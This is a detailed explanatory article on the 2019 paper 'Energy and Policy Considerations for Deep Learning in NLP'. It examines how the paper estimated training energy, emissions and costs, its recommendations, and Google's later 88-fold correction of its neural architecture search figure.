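# Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's 2019 paper "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP"

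## How the paper estimated the energy and carbon cost of training

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), a six-page paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimates the electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions and cloud-computing costs for several well-known language models. Strubell and colleagues presented it in Florence in the summer of 2019 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs that handle human language. The paper's best-known figure is 626,155 pounds of emissions for an automated search for a better model design, about what five cars emit over their lifetimes. The researchers used the same method for ordinary training runs, where it is easier to follow and check.

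The models are neural networks, which store what they have learned in millions of numbers called parameters. Before anyone uses a model, training adjusts its parameters on data until it performs its task. Each training step makes one adjustment, computed from one batch of examples, and a larger batch requires more computation per step. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum wrote that a decade earlier, researchers could train most NLP models on an ordinary laptop or server. By 2019, the models that used the most computation were getting the highest scores, and training one could occupy dozens of specialized chips for days. The chips were either GPUs, most of which came from the American company NVIDIA, or TPUs, which Google designs for itself.

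### From watts to pounds of CO2e

Developers usually published how long training took and on how many chips, but seldom how much electricity it used, so Strubell and colleagues measured the power draw themselves. They ran each model's public code with the default settings for at most one day. Every model ran on a single NVIDIA Titan X GPU except ELMo, which ran on three GTX 1080 Ti GPUs. They repeatedly sampled GPU power with nvidia-smi, a utility that comes with NVIDIA's drivers, and processor and main memory power with a similar interface from Intel, then averaged the samples. A day should be enough, since training repeats the same kind of step hundreds of thousands of times and the average draw has no obvious reason to drift.

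The training hours and chip counts came from other people: from the original papers where possible, from NVIDIA for BERT on GPUs, and for OpenAI's GPT-2 from its developers' remarks on Reddit. The authors combined all this in one equation:

$$p_t = \frac{1.58\,t\,(p_c + p_r + g\,p_g)}{1000}$$

Here $p_c$ is the average draw of the processors in watts, $p_r$ that of the main memory, $p_g$ that of one GPU, $g$ the number of GPUs in the original training run, and $t$ its length in hours. The factor 1.58 is the world average power usage effectiveness (PUE) for 2018, which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum used in their estimate. PUE is a data center's total electricity use divided by that of its computers, so for each kilowatt-hour the computers use, the building uses another 0.58, mainly for cooling.

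Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum mistakenly describe $p_t$ as the total power at a given instant. Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, but the equation multiplies watts by hours and divides by 1,000, so $p_t$ is an amount of energy, in kilowatt-hours (kWh).

A second equation turns the energy into emissions:

$$\mathrm{CO_2e} = 0.954\,p_t$$

CO2e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, expresses all greenhouse gases as one amount of CO2. The 0.954 is the US Environmental Protection Agency's national average for carbon intensity, the pounds of CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. According to *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026), the typical estimate still multiplies GPU hours by power, PUE and the grid's carbon intensity, because exact power data are missing.

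The estimate for BERT, a Google language model, shows how the calculation works. Google had trained BERT on TPUs, but the estimate uses a run reported by NVIDIA, which took 79.2 hours (3.3 days) on 64 V100 GPUs across four servers. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that this hardware drew 12,041.51 watts in total, which comes to 954 kWh for the computers alone. Multiplying by 1.58 to account for data center overhead gives 1,507 kWh. At 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, that is 1,438 pounds, or 0.65 metric tons. They called this roughly equivalent to a trans-American flight, though it is more than a quarter below their own figure of 1,984 pounds for one passenger flying between New York and San Francisco.

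### The results, and the rows without a carbon figure

Besides BERT, the paper covered two sizes of the Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design BERT and GPT-2 both build on. It also covered ELMo, which produces word representations for other programs to use, and GPT-2, by far the largest of the group at 1,542 million parameters.

| Model | Hardware | Hours | Energy with PUE (kWh) | CO2e in pounds (metric tons) | Cloud cost |
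|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (base) | 8 P100 GPUs | 12 | 27 | 26 (0.01) | $41–$140 |
| Transformer (big) | 8 P100 GPUs | 84 | 201 | 192 (0.09) | $289–$981 |
| ELMo | 3 P100 GPUs | 336 | 275 | 262 (0.12) | $433–$1,472 |
| BERT (base) | 64 V100 GPUs | 79 | 1,507 | 1,438 (0.65) | $3,751–$12,571 |
| BERT (base) | 16 TPU v2 chips | 96 | – | – | $2,074–$6,912 |
| GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | – | – | $12,902–$43,008 |

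The cost column was calculated separately, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours of training and Google's published hourly rental price. The low end of each range assumes cheaper machines that the provider can take back at any time, and the high end assumes on-demand machines. The TPU rows have a cost but no energy or carbon figure because the power draw of TPUs was not public and the authors chose not to guess it. They concluded from the two BERT rows that TPUs are cheaper than GPUs for work that suits them.

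*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) supplied the missing TPU power figures. It reported average draws of 221 watts per TPU v2 and 283 watts per TPU v3, including each chip's share of the surrounding system. Most of the team worked at Google and could measure the company's machines directly. Using 283 watts in the 2019 equations, GPT-2 comes to about 2,400 kWh and 2,300 pounds of CO2e (1.04 metric tons), more than any other model in the table. BERT on TPUs comes to about 510 pounds, a little over a third of the GPU figure. Both estimates are rough because they keep the 2019 paper's averages for data-center overhead and grid emissions, and Google's data centers are more efficient than average.

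### One chip's power as a stand-in for another's

The equation needs the power draw of the chips in the original run. Apart from ELMo, the authors measured a Titan X and applied the reading to P100s and V100s. ELMo's row involves the least extrapolation, since its developers had trained it on three GTX 1080 GPUs and the authors measured three GTX 1080 Ti. (The table in the paper says P100 for ELMo all the same, which matters for the rental price and not for the energy.)

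The measuring tool, nvidia-smi, is probably a minor source of error. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, checked it against an external power meter on more than 70 GPUs, including a Titan X, a GTX 1080 Ti and several P100s, and found an error of about ±5%. They also found that it samples only a quarter of the running time on the A100 and H100, which can badly distort the result, but the 2019 measurements used neither chip.

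Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum almost certainly estimated BERT's power draw by multiplying a Titan X reading by 64 and adding the processors and memory of a single machine, although NVIDIA's run used four servers, each with its own processors and memory. *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (2022), by Dodge, Prewitt, Strubell and colleagues, gives separate power readings for each component from training BERT base on one Titan X for 12 hours. The GPU drew 187.1 watts, and the processors and memory together drew 64.5. Multiplying 187.1 by 64 and adding 64.5 gives 12,038.9 watts, within three watts of the 2019 figure for BERT. The 2019 paper's equation makes this easy to do, because $g$ multiplies only the GPU term.

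The GPU reading matters more than the missing processors, which would add perhaps 200 watts to a total of 12,000. In its account of a record BERT run, NVIDIA gives the V100s in this type of server a power rating of 450 watts. A rating is closer to a maximum than an average, so the true draw may have been lower. But Patterson and colleagues give an average of 325 watts per V100, including its share of the system's power, for Transformer (big) and OpenAI's GPT-3. At 325 watts, NVIDIA's BERT run would have needed about 2,600 kWh with PUE, rather than the estimated 1,507.

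Google measured the training of Transformer (big) on the same type of chip. Patterson and colleagues found an average draw of 296 watts per P100, while the 2019 paper's figure works out to 189. With eight chips running for 84 hours in an average American data center, the measured draw gives 316 kWh and about 299 pounds of CO2e (0.14 metric tons), compared with the paper's 201 kWh and 192 pounds. The 2019 estimate for this ordinary training run was therefore more than a third too low. Almost all of the difference comes from the power figure, since the hours are identical and the PUE is nearly the same (1.59 against 1.58).

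Google's team could only suggest reasons for the difference. They had counted everything in the rack, including fans, power supplies and the network switch, while Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had counted only the GPU, processors and memory. The two groups also ran different implementations of the model on machines with different processors. Google's team suspected that NVIDIA's tool had sampled the power only once a minute and so missed some of it. They did not mention that the 189 watts came from a Titan X rather than a P100, which seems at least as likely an explanation as the others.

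The case of BERT is less clear, because its hours may err in the opposite direction. In *Energy and Carbon Considerations of Fine-Tuning BERT* (2023), Wang, Na and colleagues, again including Strubell, trained BERT base from scratch on four RTX 8000 GPUs and corrected their software readings with a meter at the wall socket. Training used 368 kWh before adding overhead for the building, compared with 954 kWh in the 2019 estimate. Each GPU, with its share of the machine, drew about 258 watts, more than the 188 implied by the 2019 figure. The total was still lower because training took only about 1,430 GPU-hours, compared with about 5,070 for NVIDIA's run.

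The hardware and the training recipe both differ (Wang and colleagues dropped one of BERT's two training objectives), and GPU-hours depend heavily on how well the software uses the chips. The 2019 paper may also mix up BERT's two sizes, base with 110 million parameters and large with 340 million. Its text attributes NVIDIA's 79.2 hours to "a BERT model", while its table attributes them to BERT base. The power reading was certainly for base, since the authors' GPU did not have enough memory to train the large model with its published settings. If NVIDIA timed the large model, the table row combines one model's hours with another's power. Either way, 1,438 pounds is a fair guess at the emissions of one particular run but a poor guide to what BERT base requires.

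### An average building on an average grid

The last two factors in the calculation, 1.58 and 0.954, are averages rather than figures for specific data centers, because Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum did not know where most of the models had been trained.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum explained their choice of PUE in a short 2020 update, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Modern Deep Learning Research*. They wrote that many cloud providers reported values below 1.2, but that GPUs and similar hardware can give off up to 66% more heat than ordinary servers, so they "split the difference" at 1.58. Patterson and colleagues later listed lower values for large companies. The Google sites that trained its large models on TPUs had values between 1.09 and 1.12, and OpenAI reported 1.10 for the Microsoft site where GPT-3 trained on V100s. A PUE of 1.58 may be reasonable for a university's server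 room, but it overstates the energy used to train a model from Google or OpenAI by around 40%.

In 2019, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum argued that the energy mix of Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, resembled that of the United States. Both were 17% renewable, though Amazon used somewhat more coal and nuclear power and less gas. By the time of the update, Amazon was reporting 50% renewable energy, so the researchers halved the carbon factor to 0.477 pounds per kWh without taking new measurements. The emissions estimate for training BERT fell from 1,438 pounds to 719 (0.33 metric tons), while the energy estimate stayed at 1,507 kWh.

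Whether that halving is right depends on how a company's clean energy purchases should be counted. A company can buy as much renewable electricity as it uses over a year and still draw on coal and gas at night. Dodge and colleagues argue that buying clean energy is not the same as consuming it, and that emissions should be calculated from the local grid's electricity. Google's researchers report both gross emissions, which are based on the local grid's electricity, and net emissions, which subtract the clean energy the company has bought. They subtract only clean energy from the same grid in the same hour, a stricter rule than matching purchases over a year.

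Patterson and colleagues also estimated the footprint of training Transformer (big) on the same eight P100s in Google's Iowa data center, which has a PUE of 1.11. This lowers their energy estimate from 316 kWh to 221 kWh, still above the 2019 paper's 201 kWh. Gross emissions are about 233 pounds (0.11 metric tons), compared with the paper's 192 pounds, partly because Iowa's grid was dirtier than the national average. Net emissions are about 39 pounds (0.02 metric tons), so the paper's estimate is below the gross figure but above the net one.

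## The authors' case: development costs, unequal access and three recommendations

Each figure so far describes one successful training run, with a design and settings that somebody had already worked out. Strubell and colleagues argued that such a run uses a small part of the resources that research consumes. "Training a single model is the minimum amount of work you can do," Strubell told MIT Technology Review (2019). Developing a new model, or adapting an old one to new data, means training it many times, which researchers without an industrial budget often cannot afford.

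The authors did not think renewable electricity removed the concern about energy use. They wrote that many places have little of it and that supply is limited even where it is available, so the energy used to train a network might be better used to heat a family's home.

### What it took to develop LISA

To quantify development costs, the authors examined the logs for LISA (Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention), a 2018 model that Strubell and McCallum developed with three other researchers. LISA labels the part of speech of each word in a sentence, works out which words depend on which, finds the predicates (mostly verbs) and identifies who did what to whom. The paper describing it won a best-paper award at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences.

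Much of the computing went into hyperparameter searches. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers in the network. Nobody can calculate the best settings in advance, so researchers train the model with different ones and keep whichever work best. The LISA team ran 123 small grid searches, which try every combination of a few chosen values. A grid search with three values for each of three settings requires 27 training jobs.

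The project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days. The shortest lasted three minutes, because it crashed, and the longest lasted nine days. Together they used 239,942 hours of GPU time, or about 27 years on a single GPU. That is equivalent to about 58 GPUs running constantly for the whole period.

| Work | GPU hours | CO2e in pounds (metric tons) | Cloud cost | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training LISA once | 120 | 39 (0.02) | $52–$175 | $5 |
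| Tuning it for a new dataset (24 jobs) | 2,880 | about 940 (0.43) | $1,238–$4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project (4,789 jobs) | 239,942 | 78,468 (35.6) | $103,000–$350,000 | $9,870 |

(The paper gives no emissions for the middle row; 940 pounds follows from its electricity cost.)

The LISA project took about 2,000 times as much computing as one training run of the finished model. Its emissions were more than twice what the paper lists for an average American in a year. Divided among LISA's five authors, they were about 15,700 pounds each, close to the 17,000 pounds an average American accounts for in 172 days, the length of the project. The paper suggests that training and development make up a substantial portion of many NLP researchers' emissions, and this was evidently true of the LISA team.

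These are probably the most reliable carbon figures in the paper. The hours come from the team's own logs rather than other people's publications, and 72% of the GPUs were Titan X cards, the type whose power draw the authors measured. The cloud costs are more hypothetical because the authors priced the hours at the rate for a P100, and the same jobs might have taken more or less time on that GPU.

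### One project and the rest of the field

Strubell and colleagues chose LISA as "a representative NLP pipeline". MIT Technology Review went further and called the project's emissions likely typical of work in the field. There is little evidence for that. LISA's four tasks were common, but one project's logs are not enough to establish whether 4,789 jobs was typical. The LISA paper won a prize and may well have had more tuning than most, and many university groups could not have run 60 GPUs for six months.

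The paper's introduction also makes the general claim that research and development multiplies the cost of training "by thousands of times". That fits LISA, where a run cost $5 in electricity. It can't be true of a model whose single run takes a large part of its developer's budget, because the developer couldn't afford thousands of runs.

Strubell later helped measure the ratio for larger models in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the development of the OLMo models, with 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. Development took 813 runs and 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU hours, and emitted about half as much as the final training runs. The whole project therefore emitted about 1.5 times as much as the final runs alone, a ratio far below 2,000.

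The ratio was higher for the next generation. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, found that development took 82.2% of the GPU hours for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The whole project therefore used between five and six times as many GPU hours as its final runs. They describe this as a rise from about 50% of total compute, but the 2025 figures put development at 41% of GPU hours. The 50% figure compared emissions from development with those from the final runs. The rise was therefore steeper than they suggest.

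Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the extra stages that now follow initial training (pretraining), each of which needs its own experiments. Development accounted for 68.5% of the computing for pretraining, where the final runs are huge, and over 91% for every stage of post-training, where they are much smaller. This also helps explain LISA, because researchers can repeat a final run more often when it takes less computing, and LISA's took very little.

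Company accounts independently give a similar picture. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The margins of error are wide, and the spending also includes generating synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. By these estimates, total spending was about four to ten times the cost of the final runs. The general point made by Strubell and her co-authors has therefore held up well for recent models, but LISA's multiplier of 2,000 should not be applied to them.

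### Reporting training time and sensitivity

The paper's first recommendation is that researchers report training time, hardware and sensitivity to hyperparameters when they propose a model that others will retrain on their own data. Readers could then judge whether they have the computing resources to use it. They could also tell when a new model beats an old one only because its developers spent longer tuning it. Strubell and colleagues noted that the field lacked a standard measure of training time that does not depend on the hardware, such as the number of arithmetic operations a model needs before it stops improving. It also lacked a standard measure of sensitivity, such as how much the results vary across the settings tried.

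NLP conferences now require some of this reporting. An early form, the *NLP Reproducibility Checklist V1.2*, included items on the number of training runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter, and the computing budget, running times or estimated energy cost. In 2022 the organizers of the NAACL conference added a broader checklist to the submission process, announced in *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. A completed form from ACL Rolling Review (2026), the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences, includes questions about the number of parameters, the total computing budget, the hardware and the hyperparameter search. Misleading answers can get a paper rejected without review. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed forms are now published with accepted papers.

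This is still less than the 2019 paper recommended. The form suggests GPU hours as the unit, but the amount of computation in a GPU hour depends on the chip. The question about computing no longer mentions energy. Authors can answer the hyperparameter question by describing their search and giving the best values they found, which shows little about how badly the model does with other values.

The checklist is also hard to credit to the paper, because ACL Rolling Review lists three main sources for it and the paper is not among them. One of the three is *Show Your Work*, a 2019 paper by Jesse Dodge and others on reporting experimental results. Strubell and colleagues recommended it in their 2020 update for its concrete methods.

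### Shared computers for academics

Industry had developed most of the models in the paper. Strubell told MIT Technology Review that training huge models on masses of data was not feasible for academics, especially graduate students. The paper gives three reasons why unequal access to computing harms the field. Researchers with good ideas but no large computers have to work on something else. Funding goes to groups that are already successful, which makes them more successful. Groups that cannot afford to build their own systems have to rent from cloud companies, which costs more in the long run.

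Strubell and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay for shared academic computing centers through funding agencies such as the US National Science Foundation. A server with eight NVIDIA 1080 Ti GPUs cost about $20,000, so buying the 58 GPUs that LISA needed would cost $145,000 plus electricity. They called this about half the price of on-demand cloud GPUs, which was $350,000 for the whole project.

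For a single project, buying servers is not clearly cheaper than renting them. The lowest cloud price, $103,000, was below the $145,000 purchase price, although jobs run at that rate can be interrupted. The purchase price also excludes staff and space. The case for buying depends on using the servers for later projects. If they stayed busy for three years, they could do the work of about six LISA projects at roughly $33,000 each, including electricity, which is a third of the lowest cloud price. Few single research groups could keep them that busy, which is a good reason to share them.

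Companies can also widen access by publishing the models they have trained. Lukas Biewald, co-founder of the software company Weights & Biases, said in The Outline's *How to train artificial intelligence that won’t destroy the environment* that Google might spend millions of hours of computing on a model that another company could adapt using only a few. This helps people who want to use a model, but not those who want to test ideas about how to train one. Adapting a model isn't always cheap, either. Based on 24 jobs, the authors estimated that tuning LISA to a new dataset could cost up to $4,205 in the cloud.

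The United States has since moved some way toward a shared system. In January 2024 the National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government supercomputers and commercial clouds. Unlike the system the paper proposed, it gets part of its capacity from companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft.

### Efficient algorithms and hardware

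Ganesh told The Outline that the team hoped to get the field thinking about "efficiency and not just higher and higher accuracy". The third recommendation is that industry and academia promote algorithms that need less computation and hardware that needs less energy.

Its most concrete part concerns software for tuning. Grid search wastes effort because it tries every combination of settings, including many that earlier results suggest will perform poorly. Random search tries only a sample of the combinations, and Bayesian search uses the results so far to choose what to try next. Programs for both existed in 2019, but NLP researchers rarely used them. Strubell and colleagues suspected this was because the programs didn't work well with PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard tools for building neural networks. The advice also applied to the authors themselves, who had run 123 grid searches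 for LISA.

Their 2020 update added some evidence that few AI researchers focused on efficiency. In a sample of 80 papers from four leading AI conferences, far more aimed at accuracy than at efficiency. Of the 1,149 papers that AAAI, a large general AI conference, accepted for its main track in 2019, only 40 (3.5%) had a word like "efficient" or "efficiency" in the title, though titles are a crude measure of what papers are about. NLP conferences have since made dedicated room for work on efficiency. The SustaiNLP workshop on simple and efficient methods began in 2020, and ACL Rolling Review has a submission area for efficient and low-resource methods.

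Efficient methods may not reduce total energy use. When something becomes cheaper, people tend to do more of it, and total consumption can rise, an effect economists call Jevons's paradox. Strubell raised this problem in Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *The Murky Climate and Environmental Impact of Large Language Models* (2023), while criticizing a prediction by Google researchers that the carbon footprint of training would shrink. The same objection applies to her own paper's third recommendation.

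The trend so far supports the objection. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the impacts of training models released over the previous decade. Energy use grew exponentially, and so did environmental impacts, even after they allowed for better hardware and cleaner electricity. They take this as a sign of a rebound effect. It doesn't prove one, because companies might have spent as much on training without the efficiency gains. But it suggests that the third recommendation addresses unequal access better than it addresses emissions, because cheaper training helps small laboratories whatever the large ones do with their savings.

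### The 2020 update and the decline in disclosure

The update, an extended abstract for the AAAI conference, addressed AI research in general, not only NLP. Halving the carbon factor cut the estimate for the automated design search from 626,155 pounds to 313,078 (142 metric tons). LISA's hours and costs stayed the same. Besides Amazon's renewable share, Strubell and colleagues revised Microsoft's from 32% to 50% and Google's from 56% to 100%. They noted that Google's figure included renewable energy bought to offset other power, so its data centers still had a carbon footprint.

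They added a fourth recommendation, that researchers consider where their electricity comes from. They urged researchers to report the carbon footprint of their work using an online calculator that Sasha Luccioni and others had just released. Emissions from the same amount of electricity can vary widely by location. The Outline cited figures from Luccioni's team of 20 grams of CO2e for a server in Quebec and about 736 grams for one in Iowa.

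Few developers followed this advice. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, including Strubell, examined 754 notable AI models from 2010 to early 2025. They counted a model as directly disclosed if its developers had published any measured or estimated figure for energy or emissions. No model met this definition before 2019. The share peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply, which the researchers connect with the spread of commercial, proprietary models. They credit the earlier improvement to growing awareness and to more developers releasing their models' parameters. They mention the 2019 paper as part of that period but don't claim that it caused the change.

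Disclosure was rarer still among the most used models. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many language models, publishes its traffic data. In May 2025, only one of its 20 most used models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, came with direct figures. Models whose figures outsiders could not even estimate handled 84% of the text.

Developers now often withhold details such as training time, which the 2019 estimates relied on. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training duration or parameter counts of several of their most resource-intensive systems. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their known or estimated energy consumption, with an exemption for many open models. Regulators can ask to see these documents, but developers do not have to publish them.

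## The 626,155-pound estimate and Google's correction

The paper's largest figure, the source of the "five cars" headline, is an estimate for one neural architecture search (NAS) at Google. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) describes that search. In a NAS, a program trains many candidate designs, compares them and generates new ones from the best. This automates work that the LISA team did by hand when it chose which versions of its model to train.

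The program began with the original Transformer and kept a population of 100 designs. It repeatedly picked a good design, altered it at random, trained the result on English-German translation and removed a poor design from the population. Each new candidate first trained for 60,000 steps. Once the search was under way, a candidate could train further only if it beat the average of earlier candidates, and the best reached 240,000 steps. More than 13,000 of the 15,000 candidates never passed the first of these tests. The search produced the Evolved Transformer and took 979 million training steps, compared with the 3.6 billion needed to train every candidate to the end.

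### From 979 million steps to 626,155 pounds

So and colleagues published the number of steps but no energy figure. To turn steps into hours, Strubell and colleagues used the speed of the original Transformer (big), which took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight P100 GPUs:

$$979{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{84}{300{,}000} = 274{,}120 \text{ hours}$$

They put the power draw of the eight-GPU machine at 1,515 watts. Over the whole search, with the PUE of 1.58, that comes to 656,347 kWh. At 0.954 pounds of CO2e per kWh, the emissions are 626,155 pounds, or 284 metric tons. They in effect treated the search as 3,263 complete training runs of Transformer (big), at 192 pounds each.

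The paper's results table has a second row for the search, on one TPU v2 chip, with the energy and carbon columns left blank. For this row the authors used a speed that So and colleagues had published, 10 hours for 300,000 steps. That gives 32,633 hours. (The table prints 32,623, but the costs beside it match the correct number.)

The two rows describe different amounts of work. The 84 hours are for Transformer (big), which has 213 million parameters, and the 10 hours are for Transformer (base), which has 65 million. Strubell and colleagues mention in their text that the 10 hours are for the base model, but the table labels both rows "NAS", so someone who reads only the table would attribute the whole difference to the chips.

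The text then draws on both rows. It says that the search cost "at least $150k in on-demand compute time", which corresponds to the top of the TPU row's range, $44,055 to $146,848. The GPU row's range is $942,973 to $3,201,722. Quoting $150,000 and 626,155 pounds together therefore combines the TPU row's cost with the GPU row's emissions. Google later measured 208 watts per TPU during this search. With that measurement, the paper's own PUE and carbon factor would have given about 10,200 pounds (4.6 metric tons) for the TPU row, 1/61 of the GPU row's figure.

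### The correction in two steps

In 2021, Patterson and colleagues, who included all three developers of the Evolved Transformer, began by asking what the search would have emitted on the same hypothetical hardware, eight-GPU machines in an average American data center. They said that the search had used a proxy task, a smaller version of the real training job that needs less computation, and that Strubell and colleagues had assumed the full-size job.

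The proxy needed less computing for two reasons. The candidates were the size of Transformer (base), which needs 2.3 times less computing time per step than Transformer (big). The batch was also smaller, at 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 32,768. When eight GPUs train the original Transformer, each handles 4,096 tokens per step, so a candidate in the search needed only one GPU, for about the same time per step. Together the two differences reduce the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 33,544 pounds (15.2 metric tons).

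The second step replaced the hypothetical hardware with the hardware Google had used for the search, TPU v2 chips in its Georgia data center, which had a PUE of 1.10. This gave 7,096 pounds (3.2 metric tons), 1/88 of the 2019 estimate.

| Change to the estimate | Times lower | CO2e in metric tons |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 estimate | – | 284 |
| Base model instead of big | 2.3 | 122 |
| Batch of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768 | 8 | 15.2 |
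| TPU v2 chips instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Georgia's grid instead of the US average | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The first step of the correction removes 269 of the 281 tons. The grid explains almost none of the reduction, because Georgia's electricity emitted 0.431 kg of CO2e per kWh that month and the 2019 paper used a factor of 0.433. Yet in presenting Google's findings, David Patterson told Fortune (2021), "Location made such a big difference." That was true of the data centers his team compared, but not of the 88-fold correction.

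The 2019 paper's low power reading doesn't explain the overestimate either. Using the average of 271 watts that Google measured for P100s would raise the 15.2 tons to about 22.

The 3.2 tons that Patterson and colleagues call the actual emissions seem to be part measurement and part calculation. They list 200 chips running for 6.8 days, or 32,640 chip-hours. That total is almost exactly what the published steps and speed give, and it matches the 2019 paper's TPU row. The main search used 270 chips according to So and colleagues, which suggests that Google calculated the days afterwards rather than reading them from a log. The energy is the same either way. Google added the power draw, the PUE and the carbon intensity in the second step.

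Neither the 2019 estimate nor Google's correction counted the trial searches. Before the main search, So and colleagues compared six search methods, running each three times. Excluding one method whose total they did not report, these trials took about 6.6 billion steps, nearly seven times as many as the main search, and would have emitted some 22 tons under the same conditions. Strubell and colleagues wanted researchers to report this kind of computation used in development. Including the trials would bring the total to around 25 tons, still less than a tenth of the 2019 estimate.

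### Could a reader have known?

The first step depends on two facts about the search that So and colleagues published. In describing their method, they say that training takes 10 hours "in the base size" on a single TPU v2 chip, "as we do in our search". The batch size is harder to find because a reader has to combine two passages. They give 4,096 tokens per chip in a passage on datasets, and say later that each worker in the search had one chip.

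*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) had already described the smaller batch used to train the same translation model on a single chip. Its standard single-GPU setup has as many parameters as the eight-GPU version but processes one sixteenth as many tokens per step. Counting steps without checking the batch size was therefore risky, though an easy mistake to make.

So and colleagues wrote that they "could not find a proxy task" that predicted well enough how a candidate would do on the full translation task. They had tried using part of the data and stopping training very early. Google later used "proxy" to mean something different, training a small model with a small batch on the full dataset. Someone reading So and colleagues' paper in 2019 could reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the search involved no shortcut except the hurdles.

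Strubell and colleagues almost certainly read the May 2019 version of So and colleagues' paper, which contains both facts. They cite the search's record score on the translation test, a result that So and colleagues added in May and that doesn't appear in their February version. (Strubell and colleagues mistakenly give the new record as 29.7, which was the old record, instead of 29.8.)

Google's researchers have not criticized Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum harshly for missing this. In 2021 the Google researchers agreed that the necessary information "was scattered in several subsections" of a paper some of them had written. In *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) said that the proxy had been "described subtly" and called the faulty estimate understandable, given the lack of access to internal information.

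That last excuse is more reasonable for the factor of eight than for the factor of 2.3, where it is too generous because the 2019 paper gives the base model's size a few words from the 84 hours.

### Strubell's reply

Strubell answered the correction in the 2023 podcast episode with Bender and Hanna, saying that the estimate used the information available at the time. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum had stated the hardware and carbon intensity they assumed and left the TPU cells blank. Google had not disclosed the numbers and was then upset when outsiders tried to estimate them. Strubell accepted that the estimate was wrong for this one search and said that the real figures in Google's paper were valuable.

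On Twitter, Strubell called the estimates "completely reasonable given the information we had available". Strubell said Google's were more correct mainly because the company had proprietary information, such as the carbon intensity of its data centers.

The defense works only for the second step. Nobody outside Google could have known that the search ran in Georgia or how much power a TPU drew, and a row labeled "P100x8" is not a claim about TPUs. The first step used no private data. It keeps the P100s, the average data center and the average grid, and still cuts the figure from 284 tons to 15.2. Carbon intensity is also a poor example, because it is the one item in the correction that did not change the figure.

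Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum could have roughly estimated the search's emissions on TPUs without a measured power figure. Even a guess of 500 watts per TPU, more than twice what Google measured, would have given about 11 tons using their own hours, PUE and carbon factor. Declining to guess was careful, but it left the much larger GPU figure as the only carbon number for the search. A warning beside that number that the two rows assumed different models would have prevented much of the later confusion.

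Strubell, who joined Google part-time in 2020, also objected to how Jeff Dean and David Patterson had behaved. Strubell wrote in the thread that the two, both far more senior, had used their power to try to manipulate a junior researcher to protect their own or the company's reputation. Strubell called the interactions with them "quite unnerving" and said they contributed to the decision to leave Google. Strubell also criticized Dean for repeatedly raising the old error on Twitter when it was only loosely relevant. Strubell wrote that much of the story is not public and gave few details, so this remains Strubell's account.

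On the podcast, Strubell said that Google's researchers had wanted feedback on their paper and, to some extent, had wanted Strubell to be part of it. Strubell said early drafts read like an "angry takedown" of the 2019 paper, and had asked the researchers to just report the numbers.

Patterson and colleagues were warmer in their published acknowledgments in 2021, where they thanked Strubell for several suggestions, including adding data on five large models, and thanked Ganesh and McCallum for help and feedback. This confirms that all three had some part in the correction before it appeared. The acknowledgments don't show how the discussions went, since people can thank a colleague for good advice after treating that colleague badly or after an ordinary disagreement.

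### How to count clean energy that a company has bought

The 88-fold correction does not depend on Google's purchases of clean energy. In Georgia at the time, gross and net emissions were the same.

Patterson and colleagues calculated that rerunning the search on the same type of chip in Iowa would produce net emissions of 0.6 tons, 476 times lower than the 2019 estimate. Iowa's grid was dirtier than Georgia's, at 0.478 kg of CO2e per kWh, so the rerun's gross emissions would be about 3.6 tons, slightly more than the original search's. The whole improvement over the original search comes from Google's wind contracts, which lower Iowa's net figure to 0.080 kg per kWh.

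Under such a contract, Google agrees to buy a wind or solar farm's output for years at a fixed price. It sells the electricity on the wholesale market, keeps the certificates that come with it, and buys ordinary power for its data center from the local utility. Under the usual accounting rules, a certificate from Montana in November can offset electricity used in Georgia in July. Google has matched all of its electricity use this way since 2017, and Patterson and colleagues describe the remaining carbon from its training as having zero impact.

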